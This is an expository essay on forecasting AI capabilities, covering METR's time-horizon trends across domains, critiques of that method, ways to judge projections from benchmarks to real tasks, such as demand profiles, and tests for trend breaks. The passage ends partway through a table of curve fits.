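The rows are not perfectly comparable because METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026. METR (2026) acknowledged that this slightly changed what it was estimating, but considered the new suite an improvement.

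When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. The Decoder reports that METR therefore gives no precise estimates above that level. The suite has few very long tasks, and Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human completion times for these are more often guesses. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimates for o3 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling every 3.7 months, but using 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 gives 6.5 months, and using 66 hours gives 1.9 months.

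Even so, growth was faster than some informed forecasters expected. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By early March Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged the results consistent with the model being roughly on trend.

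### Nine benchmarks from other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage for each model. For these, METR assumed that β was 0.6, its average on the software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. Where scores were available for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR estimated β as well. It also accounted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

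This shortcut can give very inaccurate results when most tasks are much shorter or longer than the horizon. On an invented benchmark where half of the tasks take people 4 minutes and half take 16, a score of 50% implies a horizon of 8 minutes, 90% implies about two hours and 95% implies nearly five hours, though no task is longer than 16 minutes. If β were really 1.2, a score of 90% would imply only 38 minutes. METR found this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where assuming a β of 0.6 made the horizon appear to grow faster than it really did. On METR's own software tasks, the shortcut's estimate was usually within 25% of the full method's.

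| Domain | Benchmarks | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | METR's tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | About 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Distances between driver interventions in Teslas | Measured differently | About 20 months |
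| Video understanding | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The first row suggests that METR's software trend was not an outlier among intellectual tasks, though rates varied within that group. Horizons on Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, doubled about every three months. Rates can also differ by a factor of two between benchmarks in the same domain. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from the same period.

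In OSWorld, a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, while in WebArena it uses websites through the text structure of the page. METR estimated that, as of March 2025, frontier time horizons on both were about 50 times shorter than on the intellectual tasks. One explanation is that the models' tools for controlling a computer are clumsy. OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 failures examined, often after the model had planned the right steps. But clicking errors may not explain why models were also weak on WebArena, where they work from text.

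METR found that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system, meaning the length of drive it has a 50% chance of completing without the driver having to take over, grew by about 0.6 doublings a year. METR used owners' reports of how far the car travelled between interventions, and converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate, with an average of M minutes between them, the chance of lasting t minutes is e^(−t/M). This equals 50% when t = M × ln 2, or about 0.69M, so an average of 100 minutes between interventions gives a horizon of 69 minutes.

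METR cautions that Tesla is probably not the leader in self-driving. Tesla's competitor Waymo has claimed since 2017 to drive thousands of miles between interventions. Under METR's assumptions, each thousand miles, split evenly between city and highway, corresponds to a horizon of about 17 hours. If Waymo's claim is accurate, self-driving in 2017 was far ahead of where language models were then on any task. METR considers the claim hard to interpret, and Waymo does not publish the data needed to check it.

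On video benchmarks, the length of the video barely affected success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, success would not fall to 50% until videos were longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed for each answer. Doubling the length of those segments lowered success by 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero. Longer videos do not necessarily require more steps, because the questions about them are often just as short. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor estimate of how long they need to answer.

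METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. It suggested that even domains with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years.

### How long a 50-fold gap lasts

A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the lagging domain needs about 23 months to reach the leading domain's current level. METR's estimate of a two-year lag for computer use comes from this calculation. A 40-fold gap corresponds to 21 months and a 100-fold gap to 27.

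The lag stays at two years only if the horizons in both domains keep doubling at the same rate. The gap then remains 50-fold, even as both horizons grow from minutes to hours. If the lagging domain's horizon doubled every three months and the leader's every four, the gap would halve every year and take more than five and a half years to close. If the lagging domain's horizon doubled every six months instead, the gap would double every year, reaching 200-fold after two years.

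For self-driving, the difference in rates matters more than the starting gap. Self-driving improves at 0.6 doublings a year and software at three, so any gap between them grows about fivefold every year and would be roughly 4,000 times as large after five years. A forecaster who knew that the self-driving trend was exponential, but not its rate, could therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands.

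### Scoring the forecast in 2026

The software part of the forecast has held up. In November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

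Models did worse on the update's tests of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement therefore seems to be improving, but these ratings cannot be converted into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

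Data from inside AI companies suggests another lag. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal estimates of models' time horizons on staff's real research tasks with horizons inferred from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, almost as large as the gap METR found for computer use. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

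If Naam is right, AI is less capable at real research than at benchmark research, and the gap is growing. But the longer horizons come from extrapolating a general index beyond the range that METR could measure reliably, so only the internal horizons are measurements of work. Critics have also suggested that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the internal horizons. Four months is also a short period for estimating a growth rate.

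METR's later updates don't show whether the lagging domains of computer use, self-driving and robotics are improving at the same rate as software, because they add only models and tasks in software and AI research. The 2025 figures still imply numbers to check new results against. The table starts from software at 100 minutes and computer use at 2 minutes in March 2025, and assumes that software doubled every four months until November 2026, reaching about 53 hours.

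| Computer use compared with software | Doubling time in computer use | Horizon in November 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up | 3 months | 3.4 hours | 16-fold |
| Keeping pace | 4 months | 64 minutes | 50-fold |
| Falling behind | 8 months | 11 minutes | 280-fold |

The first two outcomes would be hard to tell apart using OSWorld scores alone. With a β of 0.6, a model that had kept pace would complete 95% of two-minute tasks and one that was catching up would complete 98%. A few faulty tasks could hide that difference. People completed only 72% of OSWorld's tasks in its original study, so a model could score above them and still be falling behind in computer use relative to software. A proper test needs computer tasks that take people several hours. It also needs a reliable figure for software, and the 53-hour figure is far above the level at which METR warned its measurements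 became unreliable.

Self-driving would be easier to score, because the distance between interventions has no maximum. On METR's estimate, the Tesla horizon should have doubled only once in those 20 months, while software doubled five times, so the gap would have widened 16-fold. If the Tesla horizon had grown eightfold or more, that would be strong evidence that self-driving was catching up, or at least that the two rates differed much less.

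The study offers little evidence about robotics. It used 18 tasks from RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks, and took the length of each task's demonstration as its human time. METR said it still needed success rates on individual RLBench tasks, among other data, to check whether longer tasks were harder for the robots at all. Without that check, a rising RLBench score cannot be converted into a doubling time with much confidence.

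### Why horizons might grow exponentially

One proposed explanation treats a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If a system has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is 0.99^t, which falls to 50% at 69 minutes. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles this 50% time horizon to 138 minutes. The horizon therefore grows exponentially if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each month.

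The error rate might fall exponentially because developers' resources have grown exponentially. If each doubling of computing power cut errors by the same fraction, exponential growth in computing power would produce exponential growth in horizons. Domains could still improve at different rates, because the same growth in resources might reduce driving errors less than programming errors.

METR mentions the chain of steps as a possible reason why longer tasks are harder, and credits the philosopher Toby Ord with a similar observation. Ord noted that this explanation implies success declines exponentially as tasks get longer, rather than following the logistic curve that METR fits. The explanation also accounts for the video results. If a longer video does not require more steps, the model has no more chances to fail.

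But the simplest version does not fit the software data well. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. It also treats failures as random, so a model should often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when a model attempted a task repeatedly, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's curves would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Much of a model's failure therefore comes from being unable to do certain tasks, however many times it tries.

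A model that notices its mistakes and recovers from them can also complete longer tasks, even if it makes as many mistakes as before. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. Repeating an action that had not worked accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures and two of the o1 failures. The chain of steps helps explain how small gains in reliability can produce large gains in horizon, but it does not guarantee that the growth will continue.

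### Does human time measure difficulty?

A time horizon is only meaningful if longer tasks are harder for AI systems. METR therefore required the odds of failure to rise by at least 28% each time task length doubled (a β of at least 0.25). In its main analysis, it reported no horizon for domains where most models fell below this threshold. On METR's software tasks, β is 0.6, so the odds of failure rise by 82% with each doubling.

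Outside software, the time a task takes humans is often a weaker predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues found it to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even in software, a plausible stand-in for human time can fail. METR found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, had no significant relationship with whether o1 could do it. Human time can also become less predictive as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, the best models did about as well on questions that take humans longer as on quick ones, so their time horizons there are not reliable.

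For such domains, METR suggests reporting the percentage score, or measuring how fast a model works or how much it raises people's productivity. These measures avoid the problem, but they lack the common unit that made it possible to compare domains.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, from October 2026, found a difficulty within software as well. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced this with:

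log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, α is the model's ability, and f is a curve that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty. The data determine the shape of f, except that it can never fall as tasks get longer. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to a version of METR's.

The fitted curve is close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 3-minute one. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

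Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Their two versions had better average scores than METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The methods nearly agreed for the strongest models.

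The reanalysis does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on its task suite, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

However, the flat region affects how to interpret the gap between domains. A 50-fold gap between 2 minutes and 100 minutes spans 5.6 doublings, and 3.9 of them lie between 2 and 30 minutes. If computer tasks had a similar flat region, a system could cross most of the gap with a modest gain in ability. The computer-use trend would then appear to catch up quickly, but might slow once horizons passed half an hour. Computer tasks may not have such a region, since it may be a peculiarity of METR's tasks. Even so, a doubling in one domain need not represent the same improvement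 as a doubling in another. Nguyen and Fithian similarly point out that as METR's chart extends to tasks longer than those in the current suite, these could turn out to be unusually similar or unusually different in difficulty, and a straight-line method would not detect this. They also suggest that the time humans take may not be the best scale for robotics.

### Which domains have a trend line

METR could only study domains for which someone had built a benchmark and published scores for many models. These domains probably improve faster than the rest, because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score and researchers may prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR points out that the benchmarks leave out most of the key skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

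Defenders of the trend can point out that horizons grew at similar rates on the tidier and messier halves of Kwa and colleagues' software tasks, and that self-driving horizons also grew exponentially, though more slowly. The self-driving data is the stronger evidence because it comes from real roads, where nobody selected the tasks to be easy to score. But it also supports the objection, since driving was the only domain METR measured outside a benchmark, and it improved most slowly. One case can't show whether real-world performance generally improves more slowly or whether driving is exceptional.

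The human times outside METR's own suite were also rough. For LiveCodeBench, one of the researchers estimated 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on their own practice for job interviews. For MATH, the same researcher timed themselves on 28 problems and solved 24. Errors in such estimates can make one domain look several times ahead of another, and METR notes that the estimated trends are fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths.

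The shortage of benchmarks for domains where AI is weak or improving slowly is harder to correct. METR had few benchmarks on which AI had short time horizons, so it could not tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. Forecasts of when AI could automate a whole occupation depend heavily on the answer, because AI must first acquire every skill the occupation requires, and the last skills it acquires are probably those with the fewest benchmarks.

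## Predicting performance on an untested task

If nobody has tested AI on a task, a forecaster has to infer its performance from results on other tasks. Judging each inference separately is more useful than asking how "general" a model is, because skill at programming may carry over to an unfamiliar programming language but not to a meeting with a client. The forecaster can judge an inference by comparing what the results cover with what the forecaster is predicting.

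### Describing both ends of an inference

Reynolds calls this kind of inference a *projection* and proposes checking it with a *projectibility audit*. The same results can fit several descriptions that lead to different predictions about new cases, as Goodman's emeralds illustrate. The audit therefore requires a precise record of the source, where the results come from, and of the target, the cases they are meant to predict. Each record has five fields, which the table fills in for Reynolds's main example, an imaginary Ontario law firm considering a research assistant built on a language model with a high score for legal reasoning.

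| Field | Source: the benchmark | Target: the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object evaluated | The language model | The model, a legal database, search settings, instructions and a lawyer's review |
| Population of cases | Questions written to the benchmark's rules | Lawyers' requests about termination clauses and notice periods |
| Conditions | The relevant law comes with each question | The assistant searches the database |
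| Outcome | The answer matches a reference answer | The final memo has no serious defect |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns describe "legal work", but they differ in all five fields. The benchmark score can be used to predict performance on more questions of the same kind, but extending the prediction across each of the other differences requires separate evidence. Saying that the model has "legal reasoning" does not provide that evidence, because the phrase specifies no cases, conditions or outcome that anyone could check.

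The same record can describe a capability trend, where the object is a succession of systems and the period includes future dates. Applying METR's software trend to the law firm changes the population, the conditions and the outcome as well as the date. The trend's close fit to past software results is evidence only for extending it to later dates.

### Why two supported steps may not make a chain

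Forecasts often combine findings from several studies. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the law comes with the question, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for cases itself. The reviewed memos could still have serious defects, because the benchmark did not test searching and the review study counted only invented citations. If the product overlooks an important case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the final memos may have a serious defect while both findings remain true. Reynolds notes that real products have a similar weakness. The evaluation that found invented content in legal-research tools also found that the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

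Comparing the five fields would reveal that gap. A chain can also fail when all five fields match. In the invented figures below, two systems each draft 100 memos for the same requests, and the same lawyers review both sets.

| System | Drafts with a defect | Defects that reviewers catch | Defective final memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benchmark score | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| High benchmark score | 10 | 6 | 4 |

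One study could correctly report that higher-scoring systems produce fewer defective drafts, and another that reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Combining these findings would predict four defective final memos for the low-scoring system and one for the high-scoring system. But the high-scoring system would actually have more, because it mostly leaves out cases, which reviewers don't notice, while the low-scoring system mostly invents citations, which they do.

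Reynolds expresses the problem as a formula. With b for the benchmark score, d for the state of the draft and z for the state of the final memo:

P(z | b) = Σ_d P(z | d, b) × P(d | b)

The first study gives P(d | b). The second gives P(z | d), the average effect of review, but the formula uses P(z | d, b), the effect of review on drafts from systems with that score. The two are equal only if the score adds no information about the final memo once the state of the draft is known. Studies may also share questions, graders or related models, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

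The firm can avoid the chain by testing the assistant on its own requests. In Reynolds's design, lawyers list the important cases for 200 requests of each type before they see any draft, and graders then compare the final memos with the lists. The firm accepts a use if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect and if no untraceable citation survives review. Reynolds made up the results to show how one study can support some uses and not others:

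- For termination clauses, one memo in 200 is defective. The upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the study supports this use.
- When the search results also include irrelevant cases, two memos in 200 are defective. The upper limit is 3.11%, so the question stays open.
- For notice periods, 18 memos in 200 are defective. Even the lower limit is 5.9%, so the firm should not rely on the assistant for these.

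Such a study replaces the benchmark as evidence about the firm's work, but it does not show whether the benchmark was a good predictor. The firm tested only one system, and that system's single benchmark score cannot explain why some requests failed and others did not. To check the benchmark, someone would have to run several systems on the same requests and see whether those with higher benchmark scores produced fewer defects.

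Reynolds acknowledges that the audit has limits. It depends on someone thinking of the differences that might matter, and a forecaster can make a failing claim pass by narrowing it. It also cannot supply direct evidence about systems that do not exist yet, which is what forecasters most often want.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

A result from learning theory shows what would have to be true for good performance in one domain to guarantee good performance in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved it for models that give yes-or-no answers:

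ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + λ

Here h is a model, S is the source domain and T is the target.

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates in the two domains. A benchmark can measure the first.
- d(S, T) is a distance between the two sets of cases. Take any two models of the same class as h and measure how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The distance is the largest difference between these two rates that any pair produces. Estimating it requires cases from the target but not the correct answers.
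- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model in the class can achieve. It is large if the domains require conflicting answers. For example, a clause may be enforceable in one country and void in another, and a model that cannot tell which country a case comes from cannot be right about both.

The proof compares h with h\*, the model with the lowest total error. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the target is at most their disagreement rate in the source plus d(S, T). In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three limits gives the bound.

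If a model has a source error of 5%, the distance is 20 percentage points and λ is 3%, its target error is at most 28% and may be far lower. The bound is less useful for language models, because a very flexible class of models will include some pair that can detect almost any difference between two collections of text. The distance then approaches 100 percentage points, and the bound allows any error rate. The bound still shows what a forecaster must assume, including that one model could do well in both domains. Nobody can check that assumption without some correct answers from the target domain.

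The bound also applies to one fixed model at a time, so it does not guarantee that a trend in the source domain will also appear in the target domain. Suppose three successive models have source errors of 20%, 10% and 5%. With the same distance and λ as before, their target errors can be at most 43%, 33% and 28%. All three could have a target error of 25% without violating the bound, even though their source error fell steeply. A new training method or design may also change the class of models, and with it both the distance and λ.

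### Rating what tasks demand

The distance in the bound reduces every difference between two domains to one number. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each task by a *demand profile*. Its method, ADeLe, rates a task on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need to do it. The time scale is close to METR's measure of task length. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

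Each scale has written criteria with three examples per level, so a language model can apply them. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the people's consensus ratings.

Researchers can use demand profiles to examine *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Reynolds cites Bean and colleagues (2025), who documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks. The ADeLe Team compared the demand profiles of 14 benchmarks with what the benchmarks claim to measure. Of the abilities that a benchmark either claimed to measure or did measure, the share that was both claimed and measured was 40% for the best benchmark, SciBench, and zero for nine of the 14. A low share can mean that the questions also depend on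 other abilities, or that they demand too narrow a range of the claimed ability to tell models apart. The shares depend on how ADeLe defines the abilities, so a benchmark with a share of zero may still be useful for other purposes.

A test can look valid and still give wrong predictions. Reynolds describes a study by Jung and colleagues (2026) in which language models took psychological questionnaires designed for people. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, as psychologists would expect. But models that scored higher for either trait tended to show less of it in matched practical tasks.

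### From a demand profile to a prediction

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plot the model's success rate against the level of demand. They fit an S-shaped curve and define ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but it would score below 40% if the test contained many more of the hardest questions. Its ability would still be 4.3, so ability is a better starting point than the percentage for predicting performance on a task with a different mix of difficulty.

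The numbers in the next table come from a small example by Zhou and colleagues, with names added for the abilities.

| | Comprehension | Legal knowledge | Logical reasoning | Social understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The model should fail because the task demands more legal knowledge than it has. If supplying the relevant law reduced the demand for legal knowledge to 1, the model should succeed. Raising the model's logical reasoning from 4 to 5 would make no difference, so a forecaster who saw only a steep trend in reasoning scores would expect progress on this task that might not come.

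Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the demand ratings to estimate its chance of success on each question. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that, given one question the language model got right and one it got wrong, the prediction was higher for the one it got right. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks and much further on unfamiliar benchmarks.

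Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure probably comes from the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. The AUROC for GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks was 0.85.

Predictions were weakest on unfamiliar benchmarks, where forecasters need them most. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in the data, including a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model they tested, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and models have improved a great deal since. All the questions were text, and few required a model to act or interact.

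The ADeLe Team argues that predefined scales are better than the factors that statisticians extract from benchmark scores. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, produces no differences between models and so cannot appear as a factor. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because the abilities that all current models lack may be the ones that limit their performance in a new domain. The scales have a similar weakness, because they cover only abilities that someone thought to define. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their scales predicted about as well as the full set, so the exact choice of scales may matter less than having several.

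Demand profiles could help predict trends across models as well as the performance of a single model. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models had gained most in quantitative and logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and social understanding. A forecaster could track each ability across successive models and estimate when it will reach the level a task demands. Nobody has yet shown that such forecasts work, and they would still depend on the trend in each ability continuing.

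### How projections from benchmarks have fared

Several studies have compared benchmark results with performance on messier or harder-to-score work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer software tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as irreversible mistakes, limited resources and real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight. For tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks of less than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Within this range, models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15 of the features, more than any task in their data.

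The scoring method also makes a large difference to measured performance. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the original developers' automated tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. The four needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, a third of the average time the original developers took for a whole task. Their most common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting, most of which automated tests do not detect.

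METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger comparison. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI submissions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions that their projects had already merged, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the AI acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed the tests.

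The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. There is strong evidence that the acceptance rate is lower than the automatic score, but only weak evidence that it is rising more slowly. METR adds that the models, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback, and that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for models released in 2026.

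Even tests based on paid work can give very different results, so a forecast of performance on "paid work" depends heavily on which work the forecaster samples. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested models on single pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. In blind comparisons, experts rated the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional's almost half the time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) used whole freelance projects, including animation and architecture, and the best AI agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Both results date from the tests' launch in autumn 2025 and do not describe current models.

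*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* found that a model's ability in science is a poor guide to how well it forecasts scientific advances. The study used 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances that came after GPT-5.4's training data ended, the model identified the method behind the advance from four options 79% of the time. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". All six models tested tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years.

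Forecasting may not be the only difficulty. GPT-5.4 did hardly any better on advances from before its training data ended, answering 50% correctly, so the yes-or-no questions may be hard partly because they depend on small details. People answered 73% of such questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o given the same evidence. But that comparison covered only 100 advances in AI, and GPT-4o is a much older model.

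Projections from hard tasks to easy ones can also fail. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models could solve very hard college-level mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. Demand profiles will not reveal every such weakness. The first version of ADeLe, for example, covers only text, so it would miss a weakness in vision.

### Testing a projection directly

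The best evidence of how a system will perform on a task comes from testing it on a sample of that task. A small sample is enough to rule out frequent failure. If a system makes no errors on n independently chosen cases, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so 100 cases without an error imply a rate below 3%. The cases should be selected by a written rule, such as every request the firm received in March, rather than handpicked as good examples. Repeated attempts at the same case do not count as new cases. To estimate a trend, the forecaster has to keep the sample private and run successive models on it. Even two models a year apart give a rough estimate of how fast performance is changing.

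If the target task can't be tested, a forecaster can take tasks that models already do well and change the feature most likely to lower performance. For example, they might withhold the legal text, replace a written description with a picture, or have an expert judge the work instead of a program. METR's study of maintainers compared expert and automated judgements of the same code. If the drop in performance shrinks from one model to the next, performance on the harder version is catching up with performance on the original.

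Comparing results case by case is important because gains and losses can cancel out in the average. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that added irrelevant material to benchmark questions. In the typical comparison, the average score changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by an average of nearly seven points.

To test a method for predicting performance in new domains, the forecaster should also fit it to every domain but one, predict the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. Holding back random questions is too easy a test, as the fall from 0.84 to 0.75 in the ADeLe study illustrates. For trends, the forecaster should also withhold the later results in the omitted domain and compare the prediction with a simple alternative, such as extending that domain's earlier trend. If the software trend does not predict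 better than the alternative, it adds nothing to the forecast. The number of domains limits how much such a test can establish. Nine domains provide only nine tests, however many thousands of questions they contain, and all nine are domains that someone chose to measure.

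## Detecting a change in the rate of progress

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that its rate will hold or change in a known way. A *trend break* is a date at which the rate changes by more than noise would explain. Analysts looking for breaks in AI progress have mostly found one in 2024, when several measures began to rise about twice as fast. They are less sure of its date and cause, and its size depends partly on the scale used to measure progress.

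### One line or two

A single straight line, y = a + bt, has one rate, b. Two lines that join at a date τ have the equation:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

The rate of progress is b before the date τ and b + c afterwards, so progress speeds up if c is positive and slows down if c is negative. A program tries thousands of dates for τ and keeps the one whose fit has the smallest total squared error.

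Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, because setting c to zero gives the single line again. Analysts therefore penalise the extra parameters, usually with the Akaike or the Bayesian information criterion (AIC and BIC):

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of scores, k the number of parameters and RSS the total squared error. The lower value wins.

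Epoch AI ran this test on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. The best-fitting date for a break was 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Adding the break lowered the first term of both formulas by about 9. The two extra parameters added a penalty of 4 under AIC and 5.7 under BIC, so the joined lines still scored better than a single line, by 5.2 and 3.4 respectively. The BIC difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who initially thought a break as likely as not would become about 85% confident that there was one.

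Epoch AI repeated the test on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models to find out how much the result depended on a few of them. The joined lines scored better on AIC in 90% of the resamples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, which supports a rise in the rate. The timing of the rise is less certain, because the interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

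These penalties are probably too lenient. A search over thousands of dates can easily find a good fit by luck, and record scores are not independent, since each must beat the last. A stricter test is to fit each curve to early data and see how well it predicts later data.

### Epoch AI's acceleration study

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, applied that test to four measures:

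- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability, built from results on several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

It compared eight curves, listed here roughly from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
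| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Can jump and change |
| Piecewise linear | One line or two joined lines, chosen by BIC | Can change once |
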